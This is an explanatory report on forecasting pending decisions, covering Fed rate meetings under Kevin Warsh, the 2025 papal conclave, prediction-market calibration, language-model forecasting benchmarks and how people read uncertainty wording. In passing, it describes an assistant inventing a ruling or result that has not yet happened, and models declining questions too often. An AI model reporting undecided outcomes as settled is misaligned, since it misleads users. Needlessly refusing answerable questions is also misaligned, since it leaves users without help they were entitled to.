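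### A committee that gives fewer hints

All 28 meetings took place under one chair, Jerome Powell. Rugaber (2026) writes in *Warsh's gamble* that previous chairs signalled their next moves clearly enough for markets to anticipate most of them. The Fed hadn't always done this. When it announced its first rate rise in five years in February 1994, investors were unprepared, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day.

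Kevin Warsh, who chaired his first meeting in June 2026, wants markets to depend less on the Fed's guidance. He told senators at his confirmation hearings that he shouldn't "be previewing for you what a future decision might be", according to the Kent Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach*. The committee cut its statement from 341 words in April to 132 in June and removed the hints about future moves. Warsh also declined to add his forecast to the chart of officials' rate projections.

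Traders have been less sure since then. Kalshi's price for no change was 99 cents before the January 2026 meeting, under Powell. It was 72 cents the day before the July decision, under Warsh, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See a Fed Hold*. The committee left rates unchanged by nine votes to three, and the three dissenters wanted a rise. The lower price may therefore reflect a closer decision as much as a chair who says less.

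Traders still received public information before the next meeting. *Fed Holds Steady, Prediction Markets Pivot to a September Hike* (Evans, 2026) reported that they gave a September rise slightly more than a 50% chance just after the July decision. In August, Warsh said the committee would "have work to do" unless it was confident inflation was coming down. Two days before the September meeting, the odds of a rise were 81.3%, according to *Fed Hike Odds Reach 81.3% After CPI* (Francis, 2026). The committee voted unanimously to raise rates.

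The day before the October meeting, Kalshi priced no change at 92.1%, as EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 92.1% chance Fed holds rates at October meeting* (2026) reported, and the Fed held rates. The favoured outcome therefore occurred at all three of these meetings. If the three prices were calibrated, the chance of this was about 54% (0.72 × 0.813 × 0.921), so it is weak evidence that the earlier record carries over to the new chair.

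### The conclave of May 2025

Pope Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals began voting on 7 May. About half of the 251 cardinals were young enough to vote. In principle they could choose any baptised Catholic man. The next day they elected Robert Prevost, an American, who took the name Leo XIV.

Before the 2025 conclave elected Robert Prevost pope, Kalshi and Polymarket both priced him at between 1% and 2%, according to CNN. One Polymarket user made a profit of $63,683 from a stake of just over $1,000, which fits a price of about 1.6 cents a share. The favourites were Pietro Parolin and Luis Antonio Tagle, neither of whom was priced much above 30% when the voting began.

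When a list is long, a candidate with a tiny chance wins quite often, so the result does not by itself show that the markets were badly wrong. Suppose thirty candidates each have a 1.5% chance. Only one man can be elected, so the chances add up to a 45% probability that one of the thirty wins. A forecaster could correctly say that each of them was very unlikely to win and that the winner might well be one of them.

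Showing miscalibration requires many contracts at similar prices. Among 1,000 unrelated contracts priced at 1.5%, about 15 should pay out. If 40 did, the prices were too low. Contracts from the same conclave are related because at most one can pay out, so a researcher would need data from many conclaves. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told CNN he would expect papal markets to be among the least well calibrated, since they get one result every decade or two and nobody publishes a tell-all memoir afterwards.

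The previous conclave, in 2013, fits the same pattern, though it adds only one more case. Francis started at 55 to 1 against, a probability of just under 2%. If candidates below 2% had a combined 45% chance each time, two such winners in a row would happen about one time in five.

Nate Silver, an election forecaster who also consults for Polymarket, argues in *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?* that Prevost's low price had a cause beyond bad luck. In his account, it was reasonable at first to think Parolin or Tagle somewhat more likely than Prevost, though the evidence was weak. Journalists then wrote about them as front-runners, bettors read the coverage, and the prices made the coverage seem mathematically precise. Journalists and bettors each assumed that the other group knew something. The cardinals were shut away from the outside world, so no new facts arrived to correct either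 group.

Parolin's price jumped when the white smoke appeared on the second day, presumably because traders thought a quick decision favoured the front-runner. That was a sensible reason to favour the cardinals' front-runner, but the traders did not know who that was.

Silver's explanation is plausible, but he doesn't test it, for example by checking whether prices moved before or after newspapers published their lists of candidates. Market prices near 30% also left a large chance that neither favourite would win. Not all of the coverage was overconfident either. Before the vote, the Catholic News Agency quoted a commentator who thought some of the bookmakers' favourites might be less likely to win than some of the long shots.

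### When a price is a poor probability

A contract's price is what the last buyer paid, which for several reasons may be more or less than the buyer thought it was worth on average. For example, a bank that would lose money if rates stayed high may pay extra for a contract that pays out in that case, as insurance. Diercks and colleagues suspect that hedging by large institutions raised the apparent chance of no rate cuts in another market. They also found some evidence that Kalshi's prices overstated the odds of high inflation and high unemployment.

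A few people with large stakes can set a price, so a price doesn't measure the share of traders who expect an outcome. Angelo treats the two as the same in describing the 99-cent price of January 2026 as 99% of traders predicting no change. Charles Manski also showed that the same price can arise from quite different average beliefs, as *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes.

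Thin trading distorts prices most at the extremes. Kalshi's prices on rate decisions are out of date there, and they also can't go below 1 cent or above 99 cents, so an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance still appears at 1%. If many of the possible outcomes are this unlikely, the prices can add up to well over 100%. Dividing each price by the total is a reasonable first correction, but it doesn't remove the distortion in the prices of unlikely outcomes.

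Bettors also tend to overpay for long shots. Researchers first documented this *favourite–longshot bias* at racetracks. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports it in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones won often enough to earn a small profit. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost very large amounts on average, according to a summary of the study by Whelan and colleagues. Prices became more accurate as contracts approached closing.

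On that evidence, a 3% price usually means a chance below 3%. Silver draws nearly the opposite lesson from the conclave, suggesting that underdogs may be the better bet where traders know little. Both can be right, because the 300,000 contracts show a strong average pattern and the conclave is one event of an unusual kind. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi with Polymarket, warns that pooling contracts on different subjects can hide large differences in calibration between subjects. A forecaster has good reason to put a typical long shot's chance below its market price, but has no reliable correction for a sealed election.

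People with inside knowledge also make market prices harder to interpret. In early January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 by betting on the fall of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which raised concerns about insider trading. A bet from someone who knows the outcome moves the price in the right direction, but until then the price reflects only what outsiders believe. When the price moves, other people can't tell whether a leak or a rumour moved it.

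The same events led traders to dispute whether the United States had "invaded" Venezuela. They could all have read the same news reports and still disagreed about whether a contract should pay. When the wording allows such disagreement, the payout also depends on how whoever settles the contract interprets it, so the price includes a forecast of that decision.

A user's question can also differ from the contract because of a reporting error. The headline of EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 90% chance of Fed holding rates on Dec. 9* (November 2026) contradicted the article's text. The contract was about whether the Fed's target range would be 4.00–4.25% after the meeting. The range at the time was 3.75–4.00%, so the 90% was the chance of a rise. A model that repeated the headline would have given the user almost the reverse of what traders expected.

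On 4 December, Kalshi's traders gave a 95% chance of a quarter-point rise on 9 December and a 55% chance that the range would be 4.25–4.50% after the January meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026). Reaching that range in quarter-point steps requires a rise at both meetings, so if the committee raises rates in December, the chance of another rise in January is 0.55/0.95, or about 58%.

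### How far confidence can go

The Fed's committee and the conclave differ in almost every respect that matters to a forecaster.

| | Fed rate committee | Papal conclave |
|---|---|---|
| Signals before the vote | Speeches and published projections, with fewer hints since June 2026 | Almost none once voting begins |
| Realistic results | Usually two or three | Dozens |
| Past decisions | Eight scheduled meetings a year | One every decade or two |
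| Votes | Published, with dissenters named | Secret |

Signals from committee members justify the highest probabilities. In September 2026, 16 of 18 Fed officials projected at least one more rise before the end of the year (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). After the committee held rates in October, December was the only scheduled meeting left, so a price of 95% for a December rise was unsurprising. Even so, Warsh said he would not "prejudge any future decisions", and members can change their minds when new data arrive.

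The favourite's starting probability should depend on the number of possible results and the available record. With two or three possible results and a long record, a base rate alone can justify 60% or 70%. With dozens of candidates and no usable record, the forecaster should give a leading candidate a far lower probability and assign a separate one to "someone else".

Published votes help a forecaster judge how close a committee is to changing its policy. After July's 9–3 vote, the three supporters of a rise needed four more votes for a majority. But the September vote for a rise was unanimous, so all nine of the other members had switched. As with judges, treating the members' votes as independent would have been misleading, and a count of known supporters is only a starting point.

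Secrecy limits what a forecaster can learn by waiting. Traders refined their estimate of the September rate decision for seven weeks as speeches and data came out. During the conclave, they had only the colour of the smoke to go on, and there had been too few past conclaves for them to know whether a quick result favours a front-runner.

Someone who asked on 7 May 2025 who the next pope would be should have been told that the cardinals were still voting, that Parolin and Tagle were the most discussed candidates, and that neither had a better than even chance of winning. Someone who asks on 5 December 2026 whether the Fed will raise rates this month should be told that the committee will announce its decision on 9 December and that the chance of a quarter-point rise is around 95%.

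## Tests of language models on questions that are still open

Researchers test language models on open questions in two ways. Some tests check whether a model identifies questions that have no answer yet. Others require a probability and score it once the outcome is known. Models from 2025 often did badly on both. By the end of 2026, the best forecasting systems, which combine several models with web search, performed about as well as expert human forecasters. But the forecasting tests present every question as open, so a high score doesn't show that a model would identify an open question without being told.

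### Declining, forecasting and inventing a result

Suppose someone asks an assistant on 5 December 2026 what the Federal Reserve decided at its December meeting, which ends on 9 December. The assistant can decline ("the committee hasn't decided yet, so I can't say"), forecast ("it hasn't decided yet, but a quarter-point rise is about 95% likely"), or invent a result ("it raised rates by a quarter point"). The invented result will probably match the eventual decision, but the assistant would be reporting something that hasn't happened.

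Amayuelas and colleagues built an early test of this kind, the Known-Unknown Questions, for *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023). The test's questions have no definite answer. Some are about the future, and others are unsolved, disputed or based on a false assumption. Open models became much better at telling such questions from answerable ones after the researchers trained them on the set.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, which includes questions with unknown answers and questions on which a model's information may be out of date. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

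A test made up only of unanswerable questions would give full marks to a model that declines every question. But models can decline too often, as GPT-5 did in Qian and colleagues' test on economic figures.

Grading answers only as "declined" or "answered" also misses important differences between answers about a pending outcome. "Nobody knows yet" and "nobody knows yet, but a rate rise is about 95% likely" both recognise that the decision is still to come, but only the second helps someone who has to choose a mortgage this week. Researchers need a different kind of test to find out whether such probabilities are accurate.

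### What KalshiBench measured

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi. The questions in the test, KalshiBench, closed in October and November 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models received each question with its resolution criteria and had to answer "yes" or "no" and give a number from 0 to 100.

The models answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have been correct for about 60%. The models were overconfident. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model, whereas a calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

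The paper's headline results use the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the forecasts into bands, such as 80–90%, and finds the gap between the average forecast in each band and the share of those events that happened. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. Nel reports an error of 12 percentage points for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 39.5 for the worst, GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

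The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably far too high. The prompt called for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a "no" answer should have come with a number below 50. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, probably because it was reporting confidence in its own answer. If it answered "no" and wrote 95 to mean that it was 95% sure of "no", the scoring treated this as a 95% chance of "yes". If the event then didn't happen, the squared error was 0.9025 instead of 0.0025.

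Other figures in the paper support this explanation. In the top band, where GPT-5.2 gave 104 numbers of about 90 or more, 34% of the questions resolved "yes". Nel reports this figure as the share that GPT-5.2 got right. The "right" answers across all the bands add up to 121, which is exactly how many of the 300 questions resolved "yes", but GPT-5.2 actually gave 196 right answers. In Nel's separate analysis of confidence in the model's own answer, GPT-5.2 was wrong about 28% of the time above 90% confidence, so it was right about 72% of the time.

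At least three other models seem to have done the same thing some of the time:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published calibration error | Average confidence in own answer minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 12.0 points | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 28.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 29.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 29.7 points | 16.0 points |
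| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 39.5 points | 14.8 points |

The last column comes from the analysis of confidence in the model's own answer, so the mix-up doesn't affect it. It gives a minimum for the corrected calibration error, because overconfidence in one confidence band can cancel underconfidence in another. For GPT-5.2, the error rates above 70%, 80% and 90% confidence imply that the model was overconfident throughout, so little would cancel and its corrected error should be close to 15 points. An exact correction for the other models would require their individual answers.

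Based on the same error rates, GPT-5.2's corrected Brier score is about 0.25, instead of the published 0.433. Always giving "yes" a 40% chance would have scored 0.24, so GPT-5.2 still did no better than the base rate. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its score of 0.227, about 6% better than the base rate, needs little correction.

This correction weakens the case against extended reasoning. The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning still have the largest gaps in the last column, but the differences are much smaller than in the published results, and the five models differ in many other ways. All five were still overconfident after the correction. The models are now about a year old and were tested without news.

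### What search and news change

Search can greatly improve forecasts. *Automated Oracle*, a survey of forecasting systems, cites a test on live market questions in which the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Removing search from another system worsened its score by only 0.020, so the benefit depends heavily on the questions and the system.

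It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better forecasting. A search can turn up the market's own price, which the model can copy. If researchers run the test after the outcome is known, a search can also turn up the outcome, even with a date filter. In the survey's example, a search for "Wuhan" limited to the time before COVID prominently returns the city's Institute of Virology because of what happened later. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of the field, papers that claim language models beat top human forecasters rely on retrospective tests of this kind.

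A forecasting test doesn't work if the model finds the outcome, but a user in a conversation wants the model to find it. A model that has learned to treat every question about an outcome as a forecasting exercise might give a probability even when it could have reported the result.

When there is no ruling to find, news can mislead as well as help. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 25 on each of six subjects. The models answered once from the question and its date alone, and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question opened. The researchers removed articles that had slipped past the date filter. Averaged over the four models, accuracy changed like this:

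| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Average accuracy over all six subjects was 64% without news and 62% with it. With only 25 questions per subject, some of the differences may be due to chance, but the models' explanations show how news misled them. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered "no" with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. With news, it read headlines suggesting that such tariffs were likely and switched to "yes". The tariffs did not go that high by the deadline. The model had treated reports about what officials might do as strong evidence that they would do it in time, an easy mistake with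 any pending decision.

In another case, the news led the model to misinterpret the question, which was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Without news, the model correctly answered "yes". The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered "no" when given them. A similar error could happen with a court case that shares a name with a more famous one, or with a festival that two communities celebrate on different days.

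Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these may have the same fault as KalshiBench's. They asked models for "yes" or "no" and a confidence, without specifying what the confidence referred to, and scored it as the chance of "yes". On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.40. If its confidences had always been on the same side of 50% as its answers, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the score could have been at most (22 × 0.25 + 3) / 25 = 0.34. Some of the confidences, when read as chances of "yes", must therefore have been on the other side of 50% from the answers. The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

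### Questions that ask for a date

For many pending outcomes, people want to know when something will happen. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, included 139 questions of this kind in a set of more than 2,200 from the forecasting site Metaculus. Models had to answer with a single date. If the date was d days off, the error was

2 / (1 + e^(−αd)) − 1

where α sets how quickly the error grows. The error is 0 for the exact date and approaches 1 for a distant one. Of 16 models compared on the same questions, 14 had an average error of 1.00 after rounding. The best had 0.87.

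These results are weak evidence about current models. The comparison could use only four date questions, because most of the others had resolved before the newest models' training ended. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and some had trouble with the format. On the yes-or-no questions, the Llama model was right 8% of the time because it often produced long strings of zeros instead of an answer.

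A single date is also a poor way to express what a forecaster knows about timing. If a court will probably rule in June but may leave the case until the autumn, the most likely day could have only a 10% chance. A useful answer gives the probability of a ruling by the end of June, by the end of the year and so on. The large Metaculus tournaments for AI systems described below ask for full distributions over numbers, but their main results cover yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions, with no separate figures for dates.

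### Forecasts that contradict each other

Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other before the outcome is known. Suppose a model says in separate conversations that there is a 70% chance that a court will allow an appeal this term, a 25% chance that it will dismiss it and a 20% chance that it won't rule. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Someone could sell the model a contract on each result for 70, 25 and 20 cents, with each contract paying $1 if its result happened. The seller would collect $1.15 and pay out $1 whatever the court did. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

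Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency as the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In the example, that profit is 15 cents on three $1 contracts, or 5 cents per dollar. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked 14 overlapping questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and day, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, instead of their sum, 78.33%.

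The 15 models included some from 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216. More consistent models tended to be more accurate. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every appeal would succeed could be perfectly consistent.

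The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes forecasts less consistent. Adding a news headline about the company reduced consistency, as did adding remarks unrelated to the stock, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Inconsistency increased most when the user expressed optimism, or offered a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% while admitting to knowing little about forecasting. Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because the model gave the same answer 95% of the time.

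Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the inconsistency. The test covers only stock returns, but the remedy is easy to apply to other questions. For example, a model asked only whether a court will allow an appeal could estimate the chances of all the possible results together.

This kind of check also works for outcomes that are years away. Andrews and Sarkar asked about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. A developer could run the same check on forecasts about next year's court cases without waiting for the rulings.

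### Correcting probabilities afterwards

If a model's 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, the simplest remedy is to replace 90% with 75%. *Platt scaling*, a standard method, makes such corrections with a smooth curve. It replaces the model's probability p with 1 / (1 + e^(−(Ap + B))), where A and B are fitted to questions that have already resolved. Every 90% forecast gets the same correction, whatever the question is about.

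Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, let the correction depend on the question. They trained a small language model to read a question along with a larger model's forecast, and to produce a range of plausible probabilities with a weight for each. The average becomes the new forecast. They call this a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, after the mathematical distributions it uses. It learned from the outcomes of 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and also from what people had forecast. The researchers then tested it on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. For forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, the results were:

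| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.146 | 10.4 points |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 | 3.4 points |
| After the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 2.7 points |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 5.5 points |

Both corrections removed most of the miscalibration, and the simple method did almost as well as the elaborate one. The corrected forecasts were better calibrated than the crowd's, but the crowd's Brier score was still about half as high because the crowd was much better at telling which events would happen. If you pick one event that happened and one that didn't, the crowd had given the first a higher probability about 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 72% of the time before the correction and 74% after it. The crowd could follow the news while the questions were open, which probably explains part of the difference.

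A correction can also fail on new kinds of questions. Dai and colleagues applied theirs to 3,208 Kalshi questions that they had not used in training. For the open model Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the calibration error from 9.7 points to 14.8, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered it to 5.9. *Automated Oracle* describes one study in which models avoided probabilities near 0% and 100% and another in which they were overconfident. A correction that fits the first case would make the second worse, so a developer who wants calibrated forecasts of court rulings should test the correction on court rulings.

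Dai and colleagues found that a wider range of probabilities from the calibrator was a good sign of a larger error in the forecast. For example, two forecasts can both average 60%, one with nearly all its weight between 50% and 70% and the other spread from 20% to 95%, and the second is likely to have the larger error. The confidence that models reported in their own forecasts was a much poorer guide to error.

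Developers can also train the forecasting model itself by rewarding it for good scores. *Automated Oracle* reports that this cut one model's calibration error from 17.3 points to 6.0 on a set of artificially generated questions. In a related experiment, a standard training method pushed 39% of predictions to 0% or 100%, so developers need to monitor the training carefully.

### Models against expert forecasters

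The usual human standard is *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, has compared superforecasters with AI systems since 2024. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* appeared, the superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026.

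Language models appear to have matched superforecasters several months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Such questions make up half of ForecastBench, and the rest come from data series such as share prices, where software has an obvious advantage in looking up past values.

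The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the newest systems answered different questions, and comparing the two groups depends on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems have kept improving while the human results have not been updated. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

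ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price for each market question, from ten days before the forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 sets of forecasts improved on that price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 did worse than the market and none did reliably better. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. On the benchmark's 100-point index, where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 71.

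An assistant that finds a market on the right question, with the right deciding body and deadline, will therefore usually do better to report the price than to adjust it. Dominus also describes a Financial Times test on the Fed's rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. For questions with no market, which include most lawsuits and local committee votes, the score without the price is more relevant, though it comes from simpler systems than Cassi's.

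Metaculus provides a more direct comparison by giving the same new questions to AI systems, which it calls bots, and to ten professional forecasters. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team and those of the professionals into another. A score below zero means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
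| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that the latest difference between the team of professionals and the team of bots is far too small to be statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, both teams answered 99 questions, and the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from −4.9 to +2.4. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

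The best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, compared with nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of the bots, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

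These results apply to purpose-built systems rather than to an ordinary chatbot. The spring winner ran several kinds of search in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus's own bots, which each gave a single well-known model a news summary and a fixed prompt, did not reach the top ten that season. The best of them used GPT-5.1, which was no longer new. Combining more forecasts doesn't always help, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

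### What the tests take for granted

The prompt for Metaculus's own bots gives today's date and the resolution criteria, states that these "have not yet been satisfied", and requires the last line of the reply to be a probability. The model therefore doesn't have to work out whether the outcome is still pending, whose decision counts or what the deadline is. People who ask an assistant "Did they win the appeal?" supply none of this, and the question may wrongly suggest that the court has ruled.

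KalshiBench's questions had already resolved when the researcher collected them, and were open only in that the models' training data ended too early to include the results. In a conversation, a model without search should have warned that the matter might already be settled. The required format had no place for such a warning in the final answer, and the scoring gave no credit for one.

Requiring a number also hides the reason for it. A model might answer 50% because it has no information about a committee, or because it has evidence that the members are evenly divided. Both forecasts get the same score, but the user should look for better information in the first case, while there may be none to find in the second. Scores also don't depend on the explanation, so a model can do well even if its answer omits when the decision is due and what could change the forecast.

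A fuller test could ask a model the same question before and after a ruling, with and without search. A week before the ruling, a good answer would describe the case as pending and give a calibrated probability. A week after it, a model with search should report the ruling, while a model without search should make any forecast conditional on the court not having ruled yet. Graders could score the status and the probability separately, so that guessing the right winner would not offset inventing a ruling.

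## Experiments on how uncertainty is worded and understood

A model may estimate that an appeal has a 70% chance of success but write that the court will "probably" allow it. One reader may take that as 60% and another as 85%, so readers can end up with badly calibrated beliefs even when the estimate is well calibrated. In experiments, people broadly agree on how to rank such words but attach quite different numbers to them. Speakers lose little trust when they give a numerical range, but more when they give a vague warning. Most of these experiments use trivia questions, official statistics or single words without context, so they are only indirect evidence about pending decisions.

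### What people take the words to mean

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies in which people put a probability on a phrase:

| Phrase | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Definite | 99% |
| Very likely | 85% |
| Quite likely | 72% |
| Rather likely | 69% |
| Somewhat likely | 59% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 31% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 12% |

The order is sensible, but readers' ratings of the same sentence can differ by far more than the gap between neighbouring phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples that five people rated from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" got ratings from 45 to 65. An unhedged statement about where two people first met got 70 to 85, while a sentence beginning "I'm positive that" got 85 to 95. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that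 readers don't take an unhedged sentence as certain. "Eid is on Friday" may therefore leave some doubt even after the court has settled the matter, and "the court has announced that Eid is on Friday" should leave less.

A single reader may also take a phrase to mean a range of probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that a model's wording could imply. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident phrases than speakers of the other languages, so a literal translation of "almost certain" may not convey the same probability. But each language had only seven to ten raters, and GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases, so some of the difference may come from its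 phrasing. The researchers also dropped raters whose answers were far from the expected values, which makes readers look more alike than they are.

The word "possible" is especially unreliable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies, in which some people took "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50%. The average was about 37%, which matches neither group's interpretation. A reader who is told "It is possible that the court will rule in June" therefore learns almost nothing about how likely a June ruling is.

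In the same synthesis, the average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 instead of 100. If a court can only allow or dismiss an appeal, a writer might express the same forecast as "the court is unlikely to allow it" or "the court is likely to dismiss it", but the first therefore suggests a chance of dismissal about 15 points higher than the second.

Context also affects how people interpret words like "likely". Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, cite studies in which people read a "likely" diagnosis differently depending on how common and how serious the disease was. Someone who knows that the US Supreme Court usually reverses may also attach a different number to "likely to reverse" than someone who doesn't.

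### "80% sure" and "an 80% chance"

Ülkümen and colleagues focused on how statements with the same probability can express different kinds of uncertainty. They argue that "I am 80% sure" suggests a gap in the speaker's knowledge of something people could in principle know, while "There is an 80% chance" suggests that the event itself is partly random. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the event concerns the speaker, since someone can be 80% sure that a colleague will finish a project.

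The researchers first looked at 965 expressions of uncertainty in the *New York Times* from 2008 and 2009. Speakers used words such as "chance" and "likely" for 71% of future events, compared with 45% of past events and 46% of present ones. They used these words 69% of the time when they had no control over the event, but 21% when they had some influence on it.

Listeners also notice the difference. In one study, students read that Colin was "70% sure" he would win a poker tournament and that Shane thought there was "a 70% chance" he would. They were asked which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. Across ten such pairs, 105 students gave the answer the researchers had predicted an average of 7.8 times, compared with the five expected from guessing. This analysis excluded 23 students who had sometimes assigned both thoughts to the same speaker,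 but including them gave a similar pattern.

The wording can also change how people arrive at a probability. Researchers told 299 students how often their friend Tom wore a cap, and whether they had a vague or a clearer impression that he wore one yesterday. Students who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, while those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to how often he wore it. The two groups' average answers did not differ significantly. If the same holds for forecasts, asking people how sure they are about a ruling may lead them to neglect the base rate.

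When an AI model estimates what a deciding body will do, "chance" is usually a better word than "sure". Ülkümen and colleagues suggest that an applicant who hears "I'm 80% sure you'll be admitted" from a professor may infer that the professor has more influence over the decision than if the professor had said "there's an 80% chance". An AI model has no part in the admissions decision, so it should avoid wording that suggests it has influence.

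But a pending outcome can involve both kinds of doubt, and then an answer needs both forms. A model without search can answer, "I'm not sure whether the court has ruled. If it hasn't, there's a 70% chance it will allow the appeal." A single "I'm 60% sure they won" would hide the difference between the two doubts.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers might worry that users will trust a model less if it admits uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in official statistics. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, 1,484,000. One group read only the figure. Another also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third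 read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 for the bare figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The researchers then combined their four online experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium:

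| Compared with no stated uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
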